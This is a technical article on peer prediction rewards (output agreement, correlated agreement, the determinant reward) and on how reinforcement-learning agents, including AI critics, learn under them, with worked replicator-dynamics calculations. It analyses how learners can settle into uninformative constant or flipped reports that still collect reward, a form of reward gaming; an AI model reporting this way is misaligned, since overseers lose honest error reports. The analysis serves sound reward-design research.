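# Learning dynamics of reinforcement-learning agents trained under peer prediction rewards

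## Rewarding agents by comparing their reports

Peer prediction rules reward an agent's report by comparing it with other agents' reports, without using the right answer. Economists and computer scientists devised them for settings where checking reports is impossible or impractical, such as product ratings, crowdsourced image labels and peer-graded essays. The same rules can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. This is attractive when the people training the program cannot grade its output themselves, for instance when a model has to find errors in long technical work. Most of the theory, however, concerns agents that understand the reward and pick their best strategy, whereas a program in training starts from its existing behaviour and changes it a little at a time.

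### Two reviewers and a claim nobody can check

Two reviewers read the same claim, such as a step in a mathematical proof, and each must answer "error" or "no error". Nobody is available to determine which answer is correct. A reviewer's signal is their private conclusion, and their report is the answer they submit, which may differ from the signal. Each reviewer's reward is calculated using the report of the other reviewer, called the peer. A report is "truthful" if it matches the reviewer's signal, even if that signal is wrong, since a careful reviewer may miss a mistake.

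A strategy turns signals into reports. With two possible signals, there are only four deterministic strategies, which Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) describe in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. The truthful strategy reports the observed signal, the flipping strategy reports its opposite, and the two constant strategies always report "error" or always report "no error". Any other strategy, such as reporting "no error" for a third of the errors an agent notices, is a random mixture of these four. Constant reports carry no information about the signals, but flipped reports carry as much as truthful ones, because a reader who knew about the flipping could reverse it.

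Comparing reports is useful only if the agents' signals are correlated. The following invented figures give the share of claims on which each combination of signals occurs.

| | Peer sees "error" | Peer sees "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees "error" | 8% | 12% |
| Reviewer sees "no error" | 12% | 68% |

Each reviewer sees an error in 20% of claims. If a reviewer sees an error, the chance that the peer saw one too is 8/20, or 40%. If the reviewer sees none, the chance that the peer saw one is 12/80, or 15%. Seeing an error therefore makes it much more likely that the peer saw one, but still less likely than not.

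### Output agreement and the scoring-rule method

The simplest reward is output agreement. If r is the reviewer's report and r′ the peer's report on the same claim,

reward = 1 if r = r′, and 0 otherwise.

The ESP game, an online game in which two players label the same picture, used a rule of this type. The rule fails in the example because, when the peer is truthful, a reviewer who has seen an error earns 0.4 on average by reporting it and 0.6 by denying it. Truthful reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Kong and colleagues note more generally that an agent may observe a signal and still believe it is in the minority, so rewarding agreement is not enough to make agents truthful. If the signals matched more reliably, truthful reporting would be an equilibrium of output agreement, but two reviewers who always gave the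 same answer, whatever they saw, would still receive the full reward every time.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, dealt with the minority problem by treating each report as a forecast about the peer. The payer has to know the table above. The report "error" then stands for the forecast "40% chance that the peer says error", and "no error" stands for a forecast of 15%. A proper scoring rule grades the forecast against what the peer actually reports. Such a rule is a formula under which forecasters expect the highest score when they state the probability they believe. In symbols,

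reward = PS(r′, q(r)),

where PS is the scoring rule and q(r) is the probability that a truthful peer reports "error", given that the reviewer's own signal was r. One standard choice is the Brier rule. A forecast q earns 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the peer says "error" and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if the peer says "no error". When the real probability is p, the average works out at 1 − 2(p − 2pq + q²), which is largest at q = p.

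If the peer reports truthfully, then with the figures in the table, a reviewer who saw an error now expects 0.52 from reporting it and 0.395 from denying it. A reviewer who saw no error expects 0.745 from reporting none and 0.62 from claiming one. Truthful reporting is now an equilibrium, since even a reviewer who expects to be in the minority does better by telling the truth.

Truthful reporting is not the only equilibrium. If both reviewers always say "no error", each earns 0.955 on every claim, while two truthful reviewers average 0.70. A reviewer who alone switched to "error" would earn 0.68. Always saying "no error" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that all reports are independent of the signals and no agent gains by changing alone. A different scoring rule would not remove the problem. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task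 Peer Prediction*, recount a result that Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005. For two agents, two signals and a single task, any reward that relies on signal reports alone and makes truth an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher reward.

### Correlated agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way out by giving each agent several tasks. They had lazy workers in mind, the kind who declare every image clean without opening it. Two such workers agree constantly, but they agree just as often when one compares their answers to different images. Two workers who actually look agree more on the same image than across images. The reward pays only for the excess. Let A be a claim that both reviewers judged, B another claim that the reviewer judged, and C a third that the peer judged. Then

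reward = S(r on A, r′ on A) − S(r on B, r′ on C),

where S is 1 for matching reports and 0 otherwise. This is the binary form of correlated agreement. The agents must not know which claims serve for the subtraction.

Shnayder and colleagues give a small example with reports of 0 and 1. Both agents report 1 on the shared task. On other tasks, the first agent has reported 0, and the second has reported 0 once and 1 once. The first agent's 0 matches half of the second agent's other reports, so the expected reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both agents had reported 1 on every task, the reward would have been 1 − 1 = 0.

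The expected reward depends on a table that Shnayder and colleagues write as Δ. Its entry for signals i and j is

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

the probability that the two signals occur together, less what it would be if they were unrelated. For the reviewers, Δ is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 when both see an error and 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04 when neither does. It is −0.04 in the mixed cases. Two truthful reviewers collect the entries for matching signals, 0.08 in all. Every row and column of Δ sums to zero, so a constant reviewer earns exactly nothing on average, whatever the peer does. A lone flipper facing a truthful peer collects the mixed entries and earns −0.08.

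With more than two signals, paying only for identical reports can encourage misreporting. If essays are graded from one to five, a grader's one makes it more likely that the peer also saw a one or a two, so graders gain by merging neighbouring grades in their reports. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, covering 104 grading questions. The condition that protects plain matching from this misreporting held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more. Their general version of correlated agreement therefore sets S to 1 for every pair of reports whose Δ is positive. The designer needs only the signs of the Δ values, not their sizes, and can estimate the signs from the reports if there are enough tasks.

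### What the guarantees promise

These rewards are often classified as strongly truthful or informed truthful. Both properties require that no combination of strategies earns a higher reward than truthful reporting by both agents. Under a strongly truthful reward, another combination can tie with truthful reporting only if both agents relabel their signals in the same way, which for binary signals means that both flip them. Informed truthfulness is weaker because other strategies that use the signal may also tie, but any combination in which at least one agent ignores its signal must earn strictly less.

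The binary reward of Dasgupta and Ghosh is strongly truthful whenever the signals are positively correlated. The general version is informed truthful for every distribution of signals but strongly truthful only for some. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of labeling pictures, where an agent loses nothing by writing "ape" for both "ape" and "monkey" if the two are positively correlated with exactly the same labels from the peer. They consider the weaker guarantee sufficient in practice, because it still makes forming an opinion worthwhile and leaves no incentive to misreport it. The difference between the two guarantees hardly matters for a binary question such as "error or no error".

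### The determinant reward

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, proposed a reward that requires no knowledge of the signal table, not even of its signs. The payer splits the shared tasks into two blocks and counts, for each block, how often the two agents gave each pair of reports. These counts form two square tables, M₁ and M₂, and

reward = det M₁ × det M₂,

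summed over peers if there are several. For two possible reports, the determinant of a block is the number of claims on which both said "error" times the number on which both said "no error", minus the product of the two counts of disagreement. Each block needs at least as many tasks as there are possible answers, so four tasks suffice for a binary question.

A reviewer who always gives the same answer leaves one row of each table empty, which makes both determinants zero. Two reviewers who systematically disagree get two negative determinants, whose product is positive. The rule therefore rewards any stable relation between the reports, whether agreement or opposition. In Kong's illustration of systematic disagreement, with eleven yes-or-no questions, the determinants are −6 and −4 and the reward is 24.

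The expected reward is proportional to the squared determinant of the joint distribution of reports, and a reviewer's strategy multiplies that quantity by a factor. If the reviewer reports an error signal faithfully with probability x and a no-error signal faithfully with probability y, the factor is (x + y − 1)², which equals 1 for truth, 1 for flipping and 0 for a constant strategy. This underlies Kong's main theorem, that the reward is "dominantly truthful". Truth maximises an agent's expected reward whatever the others do, and if at least one peer with a correlated signal is truthful, it earns strictly more than every strategy except a relabelling, such as flipping. A lone flipper among truthful reviewers therefore loses nothing under the determinant reward, whereas under correlated agreement it would earn less and have a reason to return to truthful reporting.

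Kong's proof assumes that each agent applies the same strategy to every task, which is a strong assumption when agents can read the whole batch before answering, as conference reviewers often can. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) allows reports to depend on the entire batch. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium, since no batch-wide strategy beats it if all peers treat each task alike. But uninformative reporting can now earn more than truthful reporting. Suppose two reviewers assess four claims in two blocks of two, and their signals always coincide and are "error" half the time. Truthful reviewers earn 1 when each block contains one signal of each kind and 0 otherwise, which averages 1/4. If both ignore the claims and write "error, no error, error, no error", they earn 1 every time. Neither can do better by deviating alone, because 1 is the maximum reward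 for two blocks of two. Frongillo points out that reviewers may innocently come to base their reports on the whole batch, for instance by making sure that they do not reject every paper.

### Why reports alone cannot expose flipping

Flipping earns the same reward as truth under both correlated agreement and the determinant reward, and no rule that uses only the reports can make truth earn strictly more than flipping in every world. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves this with indistinguishable scenarios. In one world, the reviewers' signals follow the table above and both reviewers are truthful. In a second world, the labels in the table are swapped, so that each reviewer sees an error in 80% of claims, and both reviewers flip. The reports have the same distribution in both worlds, with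 both reviewers reporting "error" on 8% of claims, both reporting "no error" on 68%, and the two disagreeing on the rest. A rule that uses only the reports must therefore give the same rewards in both worlds, so if truth is an equilibrium in the first, flipping is an equilibrium in the second.

Breaking the tie between truthful and flipped reports requires information from outside the reports. Someone who knew that reviewers see errors in about a fifth of claims would be suspicious of a pair that reported them in four fifths. Kong and colleagues use this kind of knowledge to construct a binary reward under which truthful reporting earns more than any other equilibrium, including flipping. Their method requires the two signals to differ in frequency. If "error" and "no error" were equally common, swapping the labels would leave the table unchanged, so knowing the table would not help distinguish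 truthful reports from flipped ones.

A trusted reviewer is another source of outside information. Dasgupta and Ghosh state that even a small chance of a trusted, truthful agent on each task makes full effort and truth "essentially the only equilibrium" of their reward. If the other reviewers always give the same report, every strategy earns zero against them, so a rare truthful peer is enough to make truth the better reply. The qualifier "essentially" matters when the other reviewers flip their reports, because by the arithmetic of correlated agreement flipping stays the better reply until a truthful peer is as likely as a flipping one. The payer could still use a few claims with known answers to find out which labelling is in use, provided the reviewers cannot recognise those claims and treat them differently.

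Several authors doubt that flipping deserves this much concern. Kong and Schoenebeck call such equilibria unnatural and risky because they demand extreme coordination, and Shnayder and colleagues add that this coordination would earn the agents no more than truthful reporting. These arguments are persuasive for people who deliberate about their strategy, but less so for agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents never need to agree on anything, and two whose early reports happen to lean the wrong way may reinforce each other.

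### Equilibrium and the outcome of learning

So far we have considered only agents that have already settled on a strategy. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, but this does not establish whether or how agents that start with other strategies would reach it.

Under the scoring-rule method, learning can lead reviewers away from truthful reporting even though truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Suppose both reviewers start by reporting only one in five of the errors they see and never invent any. A reviewer who has seen an error then expects the peer to report "error" with probability 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. Reporting the error earns 0.648 on average, and hiding it earns 0.843. A reviewer who learns from these rewards will report even fewer errors, which lowers the peer's average reward for reporting them. Both reviewers move towards always reporting "no error".

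An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that outcome. Its size depends on the reward, how strongly the signals are correlated, and the learning rule, since two algorithms can start at the same point and reach different outcomes. An equilibrium may have a basin so small that learners practically never reach it. Under peer prediction, the outcomes that matter most are truthful reporting, flipping and the uninformative equilibria, though learners can also fail to settle anywhere.

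Evidence on this comes from proofs, simulations and experiments. A convergence proof covers every run of a particular algorithm, but only under stated assumptions about the signals and what the learner observes. Simulations can use messier assumptions, but their results are less general. Many use replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average reward. Shnayder and colleagues cite work of this type in which truthful reporting was markedly more stable under schemes that reward it more than other strategies. They also note that experiments with people have produced conflicting results on whether uninformative equilibria are a practical problem, and that the study that found no problem had many possible signals, which makes it harder to converge on one uninformative answer. Experiments with language models come closest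 to the training of AI critics, which are models trained to report errors in other work. A language model already has reporting habits from its earlier training, and these determine the basin of attraction in which it starts.

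## A two-signal model of which way learning moves

With two signals and a handful of strategies, short calculations show where learning leads under each reward. They rest on the replicator equation, which came from the study of biological evolution. Imagine a large population in which every agent follows one strategy and meets randomly chosen peers. Let xₖ be the share of agents that use strategy k, Uₖ the average reward of that strategy against a random peer, and Ū the average reward of the whole population. Then

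dxₖ/dt = xₖ(Uₖ − Ū).

The same equation describes a single agent that mixes strategies, with xₖ as the probability that it uses strategy k. With only two strategies, whose shares are x and 1 − x, it reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U₁ − U₂).

Learning therefore moves towards whichever strategy currently earns more. It moves slowly when either strategy is rare or when the two rewards are nearly equal, and a strategy that no agent uses stays unused.

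In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated this equation in several invented worlds. This section uses one of them, W2a, as its example, but the thresholds and times below were calculated by hand, not taken from their simulations. In W2a, each claim has a hidden type, 0 or 1, with equal probability. An agent examining a claim of type 0 sees the signal 0 with probability 0.8 and the signal 1 with probability 0.2. For a claim of type 1, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Both agents see 0 with probability ½(0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.325, both see 1 with probability ½(0.2² + 0.9²) = 0.425, and they see different signals with probability 0.25. Each agent sees a 1 on 55% of claims.

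These signals match more reliably than those of the two reviewers in the earlier example. An agent's peer sees the same signal with probability 72% when the agent sees a 0 and 77% when it sees a 1. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium in W2a even under output agreement.

### Output agreement

The expected rewards under output agreement, for the agent in the row, are as follows.

| | Peer truthful | Peer always reports 1 | Peer always reports 0 |
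|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Always 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a share x of the population is truthful and everyone else always reports 1. A truthful agent earns 0.75x + 0.55(1 − x) = 0.55 + 0.20x, and a constant reporter earns 0.55x + (1 − x) = 1 − 0.45x. Truthful agents earn more only if 0.65x > 0.45, so more than about 69% of the population must already be truthful. If the others always report 0, the condition is 0.85x > 0.55, and the threshold is about 65%. A population that starts with 60% truthful agents and 40% who always report 1 ends with everyone reporting 1.

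Truthful reporting can take over from a smaller share of the population when the constant reporters are divided, because constant strategies are attractive only to the extent that the agents using them agree with one another. If half of the population is truthful, a quarter always reports 1 and a quarter always reports 0, then truthful reporting earns 0.625, always reporting 1 earns 0.525 and always reporting 0 earns 0.475, so the population becomes truthful.

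The picture is similar for two agents that learn separately. Let x and y be their probabilities of reporting truthfully, and let each report 1 otherwise. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, show that in coordination games of this kind some quantities stay constant during learning, and that these locate the boundary between basins of attraction. In W2a, the constant quantity is

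9 ln x + 4 ln(1 − x) − 9 ln y − 4 ln(1 − y).

This quantity equals zero on the diagonal x = y and on one other curve, which is the boundary. By area, about 23% of starting pairs lie in the basin of truth and 77% in the basin of "always 1".

Random experimentation would not favour truthful reporting either. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, analyses the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters earn 4 each by hunting a stag together, a hunter who goes after hares earns 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter earns 1. If the players revise their choices one at a time and make occasional mistakes, as mistakes become rare they spend nearly all their time hunting hares, which is safer with an unreliable partner. Output agreement in W2a is even less favourable to the informative outcome. Against a peer that is truthful half the time and otherwise reports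 1, "always 1" earns 0.775 and truth earns 0.65, so the constant report is safer, and it also earns more once both agents adopt it.

### Correlated agreement

Two numbers are enough to describe the incentives under correlated agreement. Let d be the probability that an agent reports 1 after seeing a 1, minus the probability that it reports 1 after seeing a 0. Truth has d = 1, flipping has d = −1, and both constant strategies have d = 0, as does any guess that ignores the signal. An agent that reports two thirds of the 1s it sees and never invents one has d = 2/3. Write d′ for the peer's value, and let C be the covariance of the two signals,

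C = P(both see 1) − P(1)² = 0.425 − 0.55² = 0.1225.

Each report depends on the peer's signal only through the agent's own signal, so the covariance of the two reports is C·d·d′. With reports r and r′ equal to 0 or 1, the expression 1 − r − r′ + 2rr′ equals 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. Correlated agreement takes the average of this expression on a shared task and subtracts its average across different tasks. The terms in r and r′ cancel, and what remains is twice the covariance:

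expected reward = 2C·d·d′ = 0.245·d·d′.

This is the binary case of the general formula that Shnayder and colleagues derive from their table Δ. Two truthful agents earn 0.245 each, and an agent that always gives the same report earns zero.

The formula also explains why output agreement pulls agents towards constant reports. That reward equals 2C·d·d′ plus the probability that the two reports would match by chance if they were independent. Truthful agents receive 0.245 from the information in their reports and 0.505 from chance matches, while agents that always report 1 receive 0 from information and 1 from chance matches. Correlated agreement subtracts the chance-match term from the reward.

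Now let a share x of the population be truthful and the rest constant. The average d′ of a random peer is x, so truth earns 0.245x and the constants earn zero. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = 0.245·x²(1 − x).

The right-hand side is positive whenever x lies strictly between 0 and 1. A population of constant reporters is a resting point because nobody gains by changing alone. But it is unstable, because any truthful minority, however small, earns slightly more than the majority and grows.

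Standard stability tests can miss this. Panageas and Piliouras prove that in coordination games almost every starting point leads to an equilibrium that passes a linear test, which requires that small departures not grow exponentially. Constant reporting passes that test under correlated agreement even though a small truthful share x does grow, because it grows in proportion to x² rather than x.

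### The slow start near constant reports

The factor x² makes the escape from constant reporting very slow. Solving the equation shows that the time needed to move from one truthful share to another is the change in ln(x/(1 − x)) − 1/x, divided by 0.245. Reaching a truthful share of 50% takes about 42 units of time from 10%, about 419 from 1%, and about 4,100 from 0.1%. When the population starts at 1%, the rise to 2% takes 207 of the 419 units.

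The delay arises because a truthful agent earns a reward only when it meets another informative agent. If all peers were always truthful, the advantage of truth would be a steady 0.245, and a learner would go from 1% to 50% truthful in about 19 units of time, or from 0.1% to 50% in about 28. Starting ten times lower would then add about 9 units instead of multiplying the time by ten. The equation with x² also describes two agents that learn separately from identical starting points, each mixing truthful reports with the same constant report.

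Sampling noise makes truthful reporting even harder to learn. At a truthful share of 1%, the advantage of truth is 0.00245 per comparison, but a truthful agent's individual rewards against peers that always report 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Roughly 80,000 independent rewards are needed to reduce the standard error of their average to the size of the advantage. The replicator equation leaves this noise out. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) accounts for it in a convergence proof for a family of learning algorithms.

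If 5% of peers always report truthfully, a truthful agent near the constant state earns at least 0.05 × 0.245, or about 0.012. The time from 1% to 50% then falls from 419 units to about 153.

### Truth or flipping

So far the population contained no flippers. Let f be their share, and let m = x − f be the surplus of truthful agents over flipping ones. Truth earns 0.245m, flipping −0.245m and the constants zero. Subtracting the replicator equation for f from the one for x gives

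dm/dt = 0.245·m[(x + f) − m²].

The bracket is never negative, because x + f ≥ |m| ≥ m². The surplus m therefore keeps its initial sign. A population that starts with 2% of agents truthful, 3% flipping and 95% constant ends with everyone flipping. The equations are symmetric in truth and flipping, so each has a basin covering half of the possible starting points. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes left flipping out of their simulations, so truth did not have to compete with it there.

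The time to escape also depends on why the reports carry so little information. Learners leave a state of random reporting far sooner than one in which nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 51% of agents are truthful and 49% flip, reports are on average almost unrelated to signals, as they are when nearly everyone is constant. But with the 51/49 split, x + f is 1 and m grows exponentially, rising from 0.02 to 0.5 in about 14 units of time.

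When two agents learn separately, each mixing truth with flipping, the replicator equation changes d at the rate 0.245(1 − d²)d′ and d′ at the rate 0.245(1 − d′²)d. Each agent therefore moves towards the labelling that its peer uses more. If d and d′ start with different signs, both agents end up with the labelling favoured by the agent whose reports depend more on its signal, which is the one whose value is further from zero. This happens because the ratio (1 − d²)/(1 − d′²) stays fixed, a constant of the motion of the type that Panageas and Piliouras describe. For example, if the agents start at d = 0.3 and d′ = −0.2, the first agent's value falls to about 0.23 while the second's rises to zero, and then both move to truth. If they start at −0.3 and 0.2 instead, both end up flipping. Both approach zero only if their starting values are equal in size and opposite in sign.

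### The determinant reward

For two signals, the determinant of the joint signal table equals the covariance C. In W2a it is 0.325 × 0.425 − 0.125² = 0.1225. The expected determinant reward is proportional to the squared determinant of the joint distribution of reports, and therefore to C²·d²·d′². With the minimum of four tasks in two blocks, it equals 4C²·d²·d′², or about 0.060 for two truthful agents.

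Because the squares remove the signs, an agent gains by moving d further from zero in whichever direction it already leans, regardless of the peer's labelling. Two agents that start at d = 0.1 and d′ = −0.1 end with one truthful and the other flipping, and both earn the full reward. Correlated agreement would have given them −0.245. If positive and negative starts are equally likely for each agent, half of all pairs end with one truthful agent and one flipping. The payer would notice that the reports systematically disagree, but could not tell from the reports alone which agent had reversed them. In a large population whose members each keep to one strategy for a whole batch of tasks, truth and flipping earn the same reward and grow at the same rate, so if 60% of the informative agents are truthful at the start, 60% are still truthful at the end.

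The pull away from constant reports is also weaker for agents that change their behaviour gradually. Suppose each agent decides task by task, reporting truthfully with probability x and otherwise giving a fixed answer, so that d = x. To compare the two rewards on equal terms, scale the determinant reward until two truthful agents earn 0.245. The reward is then 0.245·x²·y², where y is the peer's probability of reporting truthfully, and a small increase in x raises it by 0.49·x·y² per unit. Using this marginal gain as the advantage of truth, and setting y = x, gives

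dx/dt = 0.49·x⁴(1 − x).

From 10% truthful reports, the pair now needs about 794 units of time to reach 50%, compared with 42 under correlated agreement.

Under the determinant reward, even a perfectly truthful peer gives the learner only a weak incentive to be truthful at first. With y = 1, the marginal gain is 0.49x, which vanishes as x approaches zero. Under correlated agreement, it is 0.245 at every x. Starting from 1%, a learner facing a truthful peer needs about 209 units under the determinant reward and 19 under correlated agreement. This is consistent with Kong's theorem that truth is a dominant strategy, because the theorem compares truth with other complete strategies, while a learner that takes small steps responds to the slope of the reward at its current position. That slope is zero when reports are constant.

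### The cost of looking

Agents often have to pay for their signals, whether in a reviewer's time or in computation that a training reward penalises. Let c be the cost of examining a claim. Constant reporters avoid it, while truthful and flipping agents both bear it. Under correlated agreement, truth now earns 2C·d′ − c and flipping earns −2C·d′ − c, so both earn less than a constant report whenever

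2C·|d′| < c.

If all peers are constant, d′ is zero and the condition holds for any positive cost. The cost therefore makes the unstable resting point stable, with a basin of attraction whose size depends on c. In a population of truthful and constant agents, the truthful share grows only if it exceeds c/0.245. This threshold is 4% at a cost of 0.01, 20% at 0.05, and 41% at 0.1. If the cost is above 0.245, truth is not an equilibrium.

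Shnayder and colleagues note that a designer who knows the highest possible cost of effort can make effort worthwhile by scaling up the payments. Their argument assumes that the agent's peers are already truthful. In a learning population, larger payments shrink the basin of constant reporting without removing it. Multiplying the reward by ten lowers the threshold for c = 0.05 from 20% to 2%, but a population that starts at 1% still returns to constant reports.

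Enough always-truthful peers can remove the basin. If they make up a fraction q of all peers, a truthful agent in an otherwise constant population earns 2C·q − c, so q must exceed c/(2C). With a cost of 0.05, this means one peer in five at the original payments and one in fifty at payments ten times as large. An arbitrarily small chance of a trusted peer is therefore enough only when looking is free.

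The two rewards differ further when an agent examines only some of its claims. An agent that examines a fraction e of its claims and gives a fixed answer on the rest has d = e. With truthful peers, its net reward under correlated agreement is e(0.245 − c), so at a cost of 0.05, each additional claim it examines increases its net reward. Under the scaled determinant reward, its net reward is 0.245e² − ce. At the same cost, an agent that examines fewer than about 10% of its claims does better by examining fewer, even though its peers are truthful and full effort would earn more than no effort.

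### From the replicator equation to training algorithms

The replicator equation is the limit of several learning rules as their steps become very small. Garrido-Merchán states this as a theorem for Cross learning, one of the simplest rules, and credits it to a 1997 paper by Börgers and Sarin. The agent draws a strategy according to its current probabilities and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability p of that strategy by αu(1 − p), where α is the step size, and lowers the other probabilities in proportion. Averaged over the agent's draws, the probability of strategy k changes by αxₖ(Uₖ − Ū), which is the replicator equation multiplied by α.

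The theorem covers any fixed stretch of time as α approaches zero. At realistic step sizes, Cross learning can behave differently near constant reports. Rewards under correlated agreement lie between −1 and 1, so the rule has to rescale them, which turns the zero that two identical constant reporters earn into ½. Each constant report then makes the next one more likely. Among constant peers, an agent that tries truth 1% of the time has about an 82% chance of never trying it again if α is 0.1, and about a two-in-a-billion chance if α is 0.001.

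Multiplicative weights is more closely related to the equation. The algorithm multiplies the share of each strategy by e^(ηUₖ), where η is the step size, and rescales the shares so that they sum to 1. For small η, a share changes by approximately ηxₖ(Uₖ − Ū) per update, and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η updates. At η = 0.1, the 419 units of time needed when starting from a truthful share of 1% are therefore about 4,190 updates. The algorithm requires full feedback, meaning the learner sees what every strategy would have earned. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) state in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that multiplicative weights, which they call Hedge, is equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete time.

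Discrete steps can still send learners away from an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán runs multiplicative weights against itself in rock-paper-scissors, starting close to the balanced mixture, and the two strategies spiral outwards. In that game one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas output agreement and correlated agreement pay both agents the same amount. Under the replicator equation, the average reward in games with equal payments never decreases, which rules out cycles of that kind.

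Q-learning keeps an estimated reward Qₖ for each strategy instead of adjusting the probabilities directly. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) gives the update as a weighted average of the old estimate and the new reward. The agent then chooses strategy k with a probability proportional to e^(Qₖ/T), where T, the temperature, sets how much it explores. In continuous time, this leads to

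dxₖ/dt = xₖ(Uₖ − Ū) − T·xₖ(ln xₖ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ).

The additional term pushes the agent towards using all strategies equally. According to Garrido-Merchán, the equation is exact only for a variant of Q-learning that updates all estimates at the same speed. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the strategy it has just used, so the equation approximates its behaviour. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) reports that learning settles at quantal response equilibria, in which agents favour better strategies without choosing them every time.

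Exploration helps learners move away from constant reporting. In W2a under correlated agreement, with T = 0.05 and a choice between truth and one constant report, the time to go from 1% to 50% truthful falls from 419 units to about 32, and learning settles at 99.2% truthful. These figures overstate the benefit of exploration, because an agent choosing at random between the two strategies is already truthful half the time. When flipping and both constant reports are also available, equal use of all four strategies gives d = 0. Learners leave this random state for truth or flipping only if T is below C, which is 0.1225. At higher temperatures, exploration outweighs the reward and reports stay uninformative.

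Policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train neural networks by reinforcement, depart from the replicator equation in the opposite direction. The network assigns a score to each possible action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Hennes and colleagues write out the update with full feedback. Multiplicative weights raises the score of an action by η(Uₖ − Ū). Softmax policy gradient raises it by ηxₖ(Uₖ − Ū), so an action that the agent rarely takes also has a score that rarely moves much. For two strategies, the result is

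dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²(U₁ − U₂).

The following table gives the time to reach 50% truthful reports in W2a, with the same nominal learning rate and the determinant reward scaled as before.

| Setting | Replicator, from 10% | Replicator, from 1% | Policy gradient, from 10% | Policy gradient, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated agreement, peer always truthful | 9 | 19 | 27 | 221 |
| Correlated agreement, both learning | 42 | 419 | 146 | 10,600 |
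| Determinant reward, both learning | 794 | 691,000 | 3,410 | 26 million |

In each setting, learning moves in the same direction in both columns because the extra factor is positive. With more than two strategies, the directions may differ because the factor changes the speed of each strategy separately, which can bend the path and shift the boundaries between basins.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this slowness in matching pennies, where one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the other. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so a learner that has almost stopped playing tails must start playing it again. They measure regret, which is how far the learner falls short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. With a well-chosen step size, the regret of multiplicative weights stays constant however long the game lasts, while that of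 softmax policy gradient grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they add a third action that always loses, softmax policy gradient's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that has drifted into constant reports faces a similar problem, because it must revive a report it has almost stopped giving.

Hennes and colleagues propose neural replicator dynamics, which removes the extra factor xₖ by skipping the gradient of the softmax function. They show that this amounts to using a natural gradient at the network's output, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than how much the scores do. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) arrives at the same relation, in which ordinary gradient ascent on softmax weights resembles the replicator equation and natural gradient ascent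 reproduces it.

The faster start has a drawback when the agent observes only the reward for the report it gave. To estimate the full-feedback update, the agent must divide by the probability of that report, so a report it gives 1% of the time gets a weight of 100. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this division cancels the extra factor in softmax policy gradient but remains in neural replicator dynamics, whose updates therefore vary more. When the agent almost always gives the same report, the advantage of truth is already small compared with the noise, and a developer has to choose between slow updates and erratic ones.

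The equations above let each strategy's probability change independently, but in a neural network the same parameters produce the reports after both signals. An update that makes "error" more likely when the network has detected a mistake may also make that report more likely when it has not. The overall frequency of "error" reports then rises, while d, the only feature of the agent's own behaviour that correlated agreement rewards, does not change.

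## What has been proved about learning algorithms

A proof about an actual algorithm has to account for randomness and finite steps, which the replicator equation leaves out. Feng and colleagues presented such a proof for correlated agreement at NeurIPS in 2022. After Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the paper, they added a condition to the main theorem and withdrew some claims about their simulations.

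### The repeated game

Two agents, Alice and Bob, work through an endless sequence of tasks. In round t, each observes a signal of 0 or 1 on task t and then reports 0 or 1. Each agent uses one of four deterministic strategies: reporting the signal, reporting its opposite, always reporting 1, or always reporting 0. They may switch strategies between rounds. The pairs of signals are independent across rounds and come from the same distribution, in which all four combinations are possible.

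The reward is correlated agreement, with the previous round as the penalty task. If aₜ is Alice's report in round t and bₜ is Bob's,

Alice's reward = S(aₜ, bₜ) − S(aₜ, bₜ₋₁),

where S is again 1 for matching reports and 0 otherwise. Bob's reward has the same form with the roles exchanged, and for the first round both "previous" reports count as 0. If Bob repeats his last report, Alice earns 0 whatever she reports. If his report has changed, she earns 1 for matching the new report and −1 for matching the old one.

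Agents with fixed strategies still earn 2C·d·d′ per round in expectation, as in the earlier calculations, but the rewards are less noisy. For example, a truthful agent whose peer always reports 1 earns exactly 0 in every round after the first, whereas she would earn 1, 0 or −1 at random if the penalty compared reports on two further tasks.

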